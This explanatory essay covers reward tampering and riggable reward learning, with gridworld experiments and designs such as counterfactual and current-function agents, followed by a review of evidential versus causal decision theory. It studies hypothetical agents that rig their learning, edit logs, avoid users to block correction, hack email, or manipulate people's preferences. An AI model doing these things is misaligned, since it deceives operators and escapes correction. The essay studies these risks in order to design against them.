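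Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when another policy would definitely have done better by every reward function the agent might end up with. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it follows its best policy. Their Theorem 7 states that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling means replacing the possible reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, while keeping the way that evidence selects among them.

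A particular riggable process may therefore work well enough with its current rewards. Its designers know only that some other set of rewards, learned in the same way, would lead the agent to throw reward away. That is still a good reason to distrust the process, especially if nobody knows in advance what rewards people will ask for.

### The gridworld experiment

To see these faults in a learning system, Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If the agent asks neither parent, its objective is half of each reward function added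 together.

The researchers trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and revises the estimate after every attempt. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have got by walking straight to the mother, whether or not it goes to her. The researchers treat that answer as the correct objective for both agents.

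| What the agent believes | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the correct objective | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four environments are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

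When the agents know that the mother will say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent also knows what she will say, but its learning process can treat banking as certain only once she has actually answered. So it walks over to "go and check", walks back, and ends up with 9.5 instead of 9.9.

The second row is worse. The standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", which yields a low reward. As long as it asks neither, the banker reward still makes up half of its objective, so it takes the money for a nominal reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct objective, it gets no reward for the money and has used up one turn.

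When all four environments are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. This saves time and does no harm if the parents agree. But they disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45.

The experiment checks arithmetic more than it reveals anything about AI systems, because it has only 36 possible states and the outcomes follow from the set-up. The comparison also favours the counterfactual agent by design, since the correct objective is the one that agent was built to pursue. If the designers had cared about the father's answer instead, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third row would have been genuine and the counterfactual agent would have averaged 2.25. But the results in the first two rows don't depend on which parent is right, because the agent already knows what each would say.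 Its learning process still gives it a reason to make a pointless trip or to avoid asking.

### Asking what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general method. Take any learning process ρ, however riggable, and choose a default policy π. For each environment, work out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions ρ would assign to them:

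P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The sum runs over complete histories. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. An example is the envelope whose contents depend on what someone would have written without the agent.

Everitt and colleagues draw the method as a causal influence diagram with two copies of the world, one real and one imagined. The agent acts in the real copy. In the imagined copy, a fixed safe policy acts and people respond to it, which produces a reward function. That function scores the states the agent brings about in the real copy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the imagined reward function. The agent's only motive for affecting the real reward function is to make it a better guide to the imagined one (Claim 5).

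If the default in the gridworld were to take the money at once, the agent would never ask, and its objective would stay half banker and half doctor. A default policy has to give people an opportunity to respond and be harmless enough that their responses are trustworthy.

### Learning the intended reward directly

A direct learning agent does without a reward function stored in its machinery, at least in principle. Its objective is the *intended* reward, which it can't observe, so it treats everything its users say and do as evidence about what they intend. Everitt and colleagues' example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

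An AI's incentive to tamper with a record depends largely on whether it treats the record as evidence about its objective or as the verdict itself. A commenter on the post *Learning values versus indifference* observes that an AI which learns about morality from button presses will press the buttons itself if it takes the presses to *be* morality, but has no such motive if it regards morality as one of several possible causes of a press.

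Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that its users want job A or job B, and that they name the job they want nine times in ten. If they freely name A, Bayes' rule raises its probability for A to 0.9. If the AI forces them to say "A", they say it whichever job they want, so the AI learns nothing from the answer and its probability for A stays at 0.5.

This works only if the AI has an accurate model of how people's answers depend on their wishes and on what the AI has done to them. It can't learn that model by checking its guesses against the intended reward, which it never observes, so designers have to supply the model. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe answers the AI has tampered with. An AI that relied on it might treat a forced "A" as a free one. The counterfactual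 method avoids this problem if the AI can learn by observation how people come to revise its reward function, and if the same process would have operated under the safe policy.

### Maximising the current reward function

The remaining design doesn't require a theory of what people intend. An ordinary agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in place by then, so it may gain by replacing the function. The remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

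Let fₖ be the reward function in place at step k, and Sₜ the state of the world at a later step t. At step k the two kinds of agent maximise

Ordinary agent: Σ fₜ(Sₜ)

Current-function agent: Σ fₖ(Sₜ)

The current-function agent can still rewrite its reward function for tomorrow, but today's function doesn't count the reward that tomorrow's function will output. The agent might prefer a more generous function today, but today's function was in place before it acted and so is already part of the settled past, even if only by a moment.

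If people revise an agent's objective function between steps, the agent may undo its own work, such as by spending the afternoon removing rocks it spent the morning fetching. How the agent responds to these revisions depends on how it plans, as it does with changes to its predictive model.

An agent that *plans around* future changes to its function has an incentive to prevent them, because the revised function would lead it to act in ways that score badly by its present one. An agent that *ignores* future changes has no such incentive, because it plans as if its present function will determine all its later actions.

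Everitt and colleagues compare the designs on a variant of the grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Passing the square where the user stands corrects the function. Two other squares switch the signs of the rewards for rocks and diamonds when the agent steps on them.

| Agent | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
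| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current function, planning around changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner that trusts the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual, with a default of going to the user and staying | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

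The agent that avoids the user protects its objective from both tampering and legitimate correction, without falsifying anything. This could be useful if accidents were the main danger. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that the training algorithm may determine which kind results, without anyone intending it. Q-learning may produce agents that ignore changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that plan around them.

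Their proof that the ignoring kind of agent has no motive to influence its reward function (Claim 3) assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that it scores states of the world rather than the contents of reward functions. The first assumption could easily fail. If other people or machines can inspect the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that it means to cooperate. For agents that plan around changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

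Current-function optimisation protects the function but not its inputs. If the function in place at the water plant gives 100 for a log that reads "clean", the AI that judges its plans by that function will still edit the log. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose combining this design with the belief-based rewards they use against input tampering.

### Correction, interrogation and changes of mind

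Designers usually want to be able to correct an AI while it is running, but the formal guarantees are hardest to keep when they can. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is because the agent can affect what people do later. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must rigorously work out a great deal in advance, including what words such as "parent" and "asked" refer to.

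A small change to the surroundings can make a safe process unsafe. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gets a reward for admitting authorised users to the private part of a forum and recognises them by a password. Checking passwords is harmless, and so is asking for them. But a bot that can send messages can include the password in its request to a user, then collect its reward when the user types it in.

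The incentive to learn can itself cause harm, even when the agent can't change the answer. Everitt and colleagues can't rule out that a direct or counterfactual agent will seek information by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating its user. At the water plant, knowing the manager's decision raises the AI's expected reward from 5 to 10. An AI that had lost the note would therefore gain by breaking into the manager's email to learn the decision, as long as the break-in itself reduced its reward by less than 5.

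Both kinds of agent may also ignore real corrections. A direct learner disregards a correction it judges uninformative, which is sensible if the user has made a mistake but dangerous if the agent has misjudged the user. A counterfactual agent disregards any correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the AI starts adding chlorine, and this is how the water plant's operators discover that they asked for too much. Under a default of doing nothing, nobody would have noticed the mistake, so the counterfactual objective still contains it and the AI keeps adding chlorine.

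Everitt and colleagues suggest building an agent that learns its objective through an uninfluenceable process but ignores future changes to that process. It would look ahead to what people are likely to want, yet have no motive to stop them replacing the way it learns. If the learning went wrong, the operators could switch the agent to a process that returns whatever reward function they had installed. This seems the most promising of the proposals, though it still relies on the assumption that the installed machinery affects the world only through the agent's actions.

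An agent with a fixed objective can still manipulate people to achieve it. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that counts how often the agent's teacher smiles, and a learning process that gives this function a probability of 1 after every history. No policy can shift the objective, so the process is unriggable. The agent could still earn a high reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

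Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for the case where people's preferences change. An AI that permanently serves the preferences its user had at the start can still change what the user wants. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although by his new standards every further step is worth −10. The AI has changed Derek's preferences as a side effect of satisfying the old ones. Everitt and colleagues' result still holds, because changing his preferences was never the AI's means to a higher score, but the result does not protect Derek from this side effect.

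Fixing the objective at the start can also entrench whatever preferences the user had then. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. A counterfactual objective instead uses the preferences people would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This allows for natural changes of mind but doesn't reward the AI for helping someone develop better preferences than those, and Carroll and colleagues find that the AI still turns Derek into a poet. All eight objectives they compare either tend to encourage unwanted influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

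It is also doubtful that human values are a settled fact. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an early post that defined the idea, one reader argues that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain is running, so an AI could discover them. Another replies that this may hold for modest preferences, such as having a pleasant time, but that people form views about the long-run future only through reflection. If that is right, an AI asked to serve those views would have no existing views to discover, and it could influence whatever process of reflection it relied on. A historical event like the manager's decision doesn't have this problem, so it is a much better candidate for an uninfluenceable objective than "what people value".

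All these results use the same prior, ξ, for every policy the agent might adopt, so like the directed-path test, they assume an agent that reasons causally. If an agent follows EDT and its choice of policy is evidence about the environment, its expected objective can vary with its policy even when the objective depends entirely on the past.

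## The evidentialist view: choosing acts for what they indicate about the past

Suppose the water plant's operators will give the AI a reward of 100 if last year's water was clean, regardless of what is in the log. The AI can publish an audit of last year's work, whose findings it has not seen, but doing so would reduce its reward by 5. The same program ran the plant last year, and programs that volunteer for audits tend to be careful. The AI therefore gives clean water a probability of 0.9 if it publishes and 0.5 if it doesn't. It considers itself equally likely to publish or not, so its overall probability of clean water is still 0.7.

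| Act | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the audit | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 | 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 |
| Don't publish | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

An EDT agent publishes, and would give up anything less than 40 to do so. A CDT agent keeps the 5, because nothing it does now can change last year's water.

The classic statement of EDT is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Gallow reports that Jeffrey saw no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring the news that you have done it, since "you make the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT but describe another point in its favour. To work out how well you would do by performing an act, you only need to consider the possible worlds in which you perform it. P(K|a) is the probability of a past event K in those worlds. By this reasoning,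 CDT's 65 is a poor forecast, because an AI that has just published should expect 85.

According to Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, evidentialists have also tended to find causation metaphysically suspect and have often wanted to reduce or remove its role in the theory of choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute between the two theories concerns Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. EDT recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually find the million. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are settled and the transparent box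 adds $1,000 either way.

The predictor does not have to be very accurate. In Gallow's game-show version of the problem, one door has a guaranteed $10,000 behind it and another has the possible million. The prediction was made by software that studied your social media accounts and is right 51% of the time.

EDT value of opening only the million-dollar door: 0.51 × 1,000,000 = 510,000

EDT value of opening both: 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000

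With these prizes, EDT recommends leaving the $10,000 behind whenever the software's accuracy is above 50.5%. Under CDT, the expected value is $510,000 − $20,000b for opening one door and $520,000 − $20,000b for opening both, where b is your own probability of opening both. Opening both is therefore worth $10,000 more whatever b is.

Evidentialists ask why people who take both boxes end up poorer if doing so is rational. Causalists answer that the predictor has given better options to people who choose badly. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) sides with the one-boxers but presents the opposing case well. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always tell you to take both. If the predictor were your great-grandfather, long dead and right only 80% of the time, leaving $1,000 in his attic would seem odd.

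Carlsmith is persuaded by imagining that you practise first with Monopoly money. The opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both, whatever tricks you try. When you then played for real money, you would feel that you were choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

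### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

In the smoking-lesion problem, a lesion causes both a fatal illness and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 10, death is worth −100, and 80% of smokers and 20% of other people have the lesion. If you apply those frequencies to yourself, smoking is worth 10 − 80 = −70 under EDT and abstaining is worth −20, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because abstaining can't remove a lesion. If p is your probability of already having it, smoking is worth 10 − 100p under CDT and abstaining is worth −100p.

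Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, you can notice the desire (the "tickle") before you decide. The desire is the bad news, and once you have taken it into account, smoking tells you nothing more. Vassend uses a version with a gene in place of the lesion and writes the condition as

P(cancer | gene, smoking) = P(cancer | gene, not smoking)

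Sophisticated evidentialists, as Vassend calls them, hold fixed whatever is responsible for a misleading correlation before they compare acts. They can also do this indirectly by following Jeffrey's later proposal that agents evaluate their options supposing they have already decided on one of them.

Carlsmith gives an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You wake up with no working clock and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work tend to be late, but many of them run because they know they are late. You don't know what time it is, so your running would not be a sign that you are late.

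The same reasoning could change the AI's decision at the water plant. Suppose publishing is connected with clean water only through the program's carefulness, and the AI can inspect its own code. If it finds that it is careful, the probability of clean water may be 0.9 whether or not it publishes. Under EDT, publishing then has a value of 85 and not publishing has a value of 90, so the AI does not publish. In this case, an evidentialist AI with enough self-knowledge would make the same choice as a causalist.

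Gallow gives three reasons why the tickle defence will sometimes fail. You may be unable to tell by introspection what you believe and desire. You may know your beliefs and desires but not how they will determine your choice. Philosophers also use EDT to assess people who act without reflection and so don't notice a tickle.

Eells thought the defence also applied to Newcomb's problem, so that EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Carlsmith finds EDT attractive largely because it recommends taking only one, so a defence that always worked would remove much of EDT's appeal for him.

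### Lewis's ostrich

David Lewis objected in 1981 that anyone who follows EDT will manage the news, which he thought irrational, and that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". But some forms of news management do not tempt a rational evidentialist. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 70% confident that their candidate lost yesterday's election. Writing a victory headline across the morning paper would leave that confidence at 70%. Likewise, an AI that edits a log and remembers doing so would not change its own confidence about the events the log records.

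Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT but relied on the wrong case, Newcomb's problem. Taking one box need not be a way of managing the news, because there can be other reasons to do it. Under functional decision theory, for example, you choose as if you were determining the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model of you.

In a new case, captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Over two rounds, a coloured light gives him evidence about the toss. After tails, the light has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and after heads the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. The captors erase his memory after each decision, so he can't tell which round he is in, and he is certain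 he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

If John's policy is not to pay, he can expect 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so seeing red makes torture 90% likely. If his policy is to pay, he can expect 1.89 and 0.29, which makes torture about 86.7% likely. Paying is better news, so EDT tells him to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein get these figures from a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. This avoids a dispute about how to reason when you can't tell two moments apart.

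John gets only extra red lights, which make each one less alarming. The captors torture those who pay exactly as often as those who don't, so the question "why aren't you rich?" now counts against EDT. The tickle defence does not help, because the evidence comes from John's actual choice and no earlier feeling can replace it.

In John's case, the light is a record of the coin toss. John cares only about the toss, yet under EDT he should pay to make the record less reliable. So an objective that depends on the event does not always remove an evidentialist's motive to tamper with the record. The motive depends on John's loss of memory, since he would gain nothing if he knew whether he had already rigged the light. An AI that starts each session with no memory of the last one could be in a similar position if it might already have altered the log it is reading.

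EDT can also recommend paying to leave a record unread. In a variation on Newcomb's problem, the experimenters will show you what is in the opaque box unless you give them $1. You know that if you see the contents, you will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If you don't look, you will take only the opaque box and probably find the million, so under EDT you should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging than John's case, because your dollar prevents a later choice you now think is bad, whereas John's dollar doesn't affect any decision that matters to him.

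### When a causalist should attend to the news

Gallow agrees with Lewis that acts should not get credit for good news about what the world has already provided, but thinks CDT is wrong to ignore all news. An act can also be evidence about how much good it will do, and Gallow thinks agents should consider that evidence.

In a case called Death in Damascus, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted you would go. Survival is worth 10. The chance that you meet Death is 90% if you go to Damascus and 60% if you go to Aleppo. Let a be your probability of going to Aleppo. CDT values Aleppo at 9 − 5a and Damascus at 1 + 5a. It therefore recommends Aleppo when a is below 0.8 and Damascus when a is above 0.8, so its recommendation changes as you become convinced that you will follow it.

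Gallow proposes comparing your choice with the alternative, given that you have made it. If you go to Aleppo, your chance of survival is 40%, and it would have been 60% in Damascus, so you have probably made things worse by 2. If you go to Damascus, your chance is 10%, and it would have been 90% in Aleppo, so you have probably made things worse by 8. Aleppo is the better choice, and it remains so even if you become convinced that you will go there.

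In Newcomb's problem, opening both doors earns an extra $10,000 whatever the software predicted, so Gallow still recommends opening both. At the water plant, publishing leaves the AI 5 worse off whether or not the water was clean, so under Gallow's theory the AI should not publish. That recommendation could change if the *effect* of publishing depended on the past. Suppose the audit would win the plant a contract if the water had been clean and lose it one if not. Publishing would then be evidence that publishing does good, and the AI should take that evidence into account.

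### The chief who dances after the hunt

The AI that publishes an audit does not need to think it is influencing last year's water. In "Bringing About the Past" (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett described someone who does try to influence the past. A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their bravery. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return, after which observers tell the chief how they behaved. The chief dances for all six days so that the young men will be brave, even though the hunt is over before the last two.

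Dummett rejects a natural objection to the chief's dancing, that the men have either been brave or not, so the dancing is either unnecessary or useless. The same reasoning would imply that there is no point in taking shelter during an air raid, because people will either be killed or not. If the argument is bad when it concerns the future, the chief may ask why it should be any better when it concerns the past.

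A better challenge is to ask the chief to dance after the observers have told him that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report is true, the link between dancing and bravery is weaker than he thought. If he tries to dance and can't, dancing is not entirely in his power. He could also dance and later discover that the observers were wrong. If that kept happening, he would have to stop trusting any report about the hunt that he hears before deciding whether to dance.

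Dummett concludes that the chief cannot hold three beliefs together: that dancing makes earlier bravery more likely, that he is free to dance or not, and that he can find out whether the men were brave independently of what he intends to do. We find it absurd to try to bring about the past because we take the third belief for granted. Dummett thinks someone who gave it up could coherently dance for a hunt that had already taken place.

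Records can therefore change what an evidentialist AI chooses. If the AI at the water plant can read a fully reliable log before deciding, its probability that last year's water was clean will be 0 or 1 whether or not it publishes, so under EDT publishing is worth 5 less than doing nothing. The audit has evidential value only while the AI is uncertain about last year's water. To stop an evidentialist AI from choosing acts as signs of a good past, an operator could first show it a trustworthy record.

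### The cold-water experiment

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. They recruited 38 undergraduates for what they called a study of the psychological and medical aspects of athletics, according to the popular account *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Each student held a forearm in cold circulating water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told the students that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some students heard that a healthy heart would increase their tolerance after exercise, and the others heard that it would reduce it. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water.

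Students who thought greater tolerance was a good sign kept their arms in an average of 11.84 seconds longer than before, while those who thought it was a bad sign took them out 7.63 seconds sooner. Only nine of the 38 admitted they had tried to change their tolerance. About 60% of the students who denied it believed they had the healthier kind of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

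That difference fits the tickle defence. If you know that you kept your arm in the water to get a good result, that result is weak evidence about your heart. Managing the news seems to have worked mainly for students who did not realise they were doing it. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) propose that such self-deception depends on imprecision, which lets people treat a deliberate act as something they merely observed. They tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task.

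Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied shifting their tolerance also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, considers this unconscious belief unnecessary. In his view, a student who wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one could have been moved to hold out longer without believing at any level that they were doing so.

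Even if the students were managing the news, they may not have been following EDT. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, model the experiment by adding what they call diagnostic utility to the ordinary utility of an act:

total utility = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ) · p(θ|x)

Here x is the time spent in the water, θ is the hidden trait, v(θ) is the pleasure or pain of discovering it, p(θ|x) is its probability given the time, and λ is the weight the person gives to such discoveries. A causalist who wanted to feel reassured could also keep their arm in the water, because the reassurance is an *effect* of doing so. The students may also have wanted the researchers to think they were healthy. Wanting to look tough would not explain the whole result, because the students who thought greater tolerance was a bad sign gave up sooner.

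Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment avoids some of these difficulties, although it measured only what people said they would do. They gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, students could see their own vote as a sign that like-minded people would also vote. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, even though one vote would have had the same effect under both theories.

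### Copies and predictors

A voter's choice is only loosely correlated with the choices of like-minded people. Carlsmith argues that when such a correlation is close enough, you can in a sense control events you don't cause, including past ones.

Suppose you are a deterministic AI system with a perfect copy far away that receives the same inputs as you. Each of you can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000, and you care only about your own money. If you start out 99% sure that your copy will take the $1,000, then under causal decision theory (CDT) that probability stays fixed, so sending the million has an expected value of $10,000 and taking the thousand $11,000. But unless a computer malfunctions, your copy will do whatever you do. If you wanted some words to appear on its whiteboard, you could write them on your own. So you will either both get a million or both get a thousand,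 and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to choose the thousand.

The same reasoning can apply to the past. Suppose someone saves a copy of your program on Monday, along with the inputs that you will receive on Friday, and locks both away. The saved program's response to those inputs is already settled. On Friday you make your choice, then run the saved copy and watch it choose the same thing. Your choice on Friday determined, in Carlsmith's sense, what had been true of the program since Monday, although it did not change anything about Monday. Ahmed has used a similar idea to construct bets on the past in a deterministic world.

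Carlsmith and a causalist can both accept ordinary physics and agree about every cause and effect in the story, yet disagree about whether to hold the probabilities of past events fixed when choosing. *notes on can you control the past*, a published reply to Carlsmith's essay, attributes much of his feeling that something magical is going on to a faulty framing of the situation.

Merely symptomatic acts are different, as the practice runs with Monopoly money show. With a perfect copy, you can act on any whim and the copy will still match you. Now suppose that half the population has the smoking lesion, and that you live through a series of practice lives in which you always refuse to smoke. If the correlation held, you would keep being born without the lesion, and the 50% rate could not last. The correlation probably exists only because people smoke for their usual reasons, and it would break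 down if they chose for other reasons.

The water plant could be either kind of case. If careful programs just tend to publish audits, publishing is a symptom, and an AI that published to get good news might no longer resemble the careful programs that produced the correlation. But if last year's copy faced the same decision the AI faces now, with the same inputs, and clean water depended on the copy's decision, the AI could infer from its own choice exactly what the copy had done, whatever its reasons for choosing. Most real cases would fall between these two, because a program that has been retrained or has read a different log is only an imperfect copy of its earlier self.

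### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

The case that most troubles Carlsmith about EDT involves a letter from an accurate predictor. Termites would do $1 million of damage to your house, and you don't know whether you have them. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you would pay her $1,000 on receiving it. If you pay after receiving the letter, you almost certainly don't have termites, so under EDT you should pay.

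Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong. People who would pay receive the letter whenever they don't have termites, so their average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse receive it only when they have termites, and lose $10,000 on average. Both groups have termites equally often, so the payers' policy only gets them more letters.

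Updateless reasoning avoids this mistake. Abram Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) describes an updateless agent as one that uses some other decision theory, such as EDT or CDT, to choose a complete policy as soon as it comes into existence, and then keeps to it. Before any letter has arrived, refusing is the better policy. If the predictor instead infests the house of anyone she expects to refuse, paying is the better policy to adopt in advance, because it costs $1,000 a year and prevents the termites.

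An updateless agent can also take one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to acausal influence, because a policy adopted before the prediction helps cause the prediction. Similarly, suppose a manager at the water plant replaced the filters last year only if she predicted that the AI would publish an audit this year. If the AI already had its policy when she made her prediction, that policy helped cause the clean water, and even a causalist could have recommended the policy in advance.

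One drawback is that an updateless agent sometimes has to give up money even when it knows exactly what each option will pay. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent and the agent could see the million, it might still leave the $1,000 behind. Carlsmith does not regard this as decisive. He worries more about which earlier point of view the agent should adopt, because there may never have been a time when it knew everything it was supposed to remember and nothing it was supposed to forget.

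Demski also looks for a case in which EDT fails even with updateless reasoning. The usual smoking-lesion problem doesn't work because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, and that correlation would not exist if everyone followed EDT and refused to smoke. Demski replaces the people with equal numbers of two types of robot. One type gains 10 from smoking and the other loses 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each destroyed robot loses 100. The robots use their preferences to calculate what to do but can't observe them. On rare occasions, they also smoke at random.

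A smoke-loving robot that follows EDT will smoke willingly only if smoking raises its probability of destruction by no more than 0.1, because an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 cancels the gain of 10 from smoking. The robots therefore reach an equilibrium in which about 60% of those that smoke are smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as robots that smoke by accident. Nearly all smoke-lovers that follow EDT give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that they are smoke-lovers, while those that follow CDT simply smoke. Choosing a policy earlier would not help, because each robot has had its preferences from the start and so has no useful earlier point of view.

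Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but doesn't think it's an unrealistic extrapolation of AI systems. A commenter on the post objects that the same ignorance can mislead CDT. In the commenter's example, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive. A smoke-loving robot that starts out 50% sure of its type calculates an expected value of −40 for smoking under CDT and refuses. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it must be one, and it correctly expects 10. Another commenter defends CDT's answer, arguing that a robot that can't observe its preferences shouldn't be able to learn them from its calculation.

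## The causalist view: holding the past fixed

A causalist agent judges all its options against the same past. This makes causal decision theory (CDT) attractive as a design rule for an AI whose objective depends on past events, because the AI can gain nothing by choosing acts that are merely evidence that those events went well.

Let K again stand for one way that the facts outside the agent's influence might be, and suppose the objective v depends only on those facts. Now add some other aim w that the agent's acts can affect, so that u(a,K) = v(K) + w(a,K). Under CDT:

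Past alone: value of a = Σ P(K) · v(K)

Mixed: value of a − value of b = Σ P(K) · [w(a,K) − w(b,K)]

The act a doesn't appear on the right of the first line, so every act is worth the same. In the second line v cancels, and only the other aim affects the choice. When the AI at the water plant considers publishing an audit, only the drawback of publishing affects its choice, so it would refuse even if the reward for clean water were a million. Under EDT the reward does affect the choice, because clean water is more probable given that the AI publishes.

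The past event cancels out only if the objective adds it as a separate term, not if it affects what an act is worth, as it did when the manager chose between flushing the pipes and replacing a filter.

An AI that ranks all acts equally also has no preference for doing nothing. If its objective depended only on last year's water, it would have no reason to avoid flooding the control room. Its designers would need to give it other aims or a default for breaking ties.

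### A bet on the past

Holding the past fixed has an odd consequence if the world is deterministic, meaning that its state at any one time and the laws of nature together settle everything else that happens. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed (2010) illustrates this with Suzie, who must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

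| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

In the exact version, P concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, which Suzie clearly can't affect. If p is her probability for P, then:

CDT value of Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

CDT value of Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and collect a dollar from her every time she followed CDT.

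Ahmed argues that a causalist has to include winning $10 and losing $10 in the table, even though neither can occur. Without them, Bet 1 loses a dollar and Bet 2 wins one. But CDT considers what would happen if Suzie took each bet, including the one she doesn't take. Before she decides, she gives P some probability, and since neither bet can affect P, CDT has to use that same probability for winning $10 with Bet 1.

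The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causalists accept that a rational person does worse. But Ahmed reports that everyone who heard about Suzie's bets, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must somehow recommend it too. The cases also differ because sensible people believe in determinism, whereas few believe in perfect predictors.

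The problem can also arise when the laws involve chance. Suppose some fact Q about the distant past is 80% likely if Suzie takes Bet 2 and 20% likely if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is $2 better either way, so CDT recommends it. Yet people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 win 20 cents.

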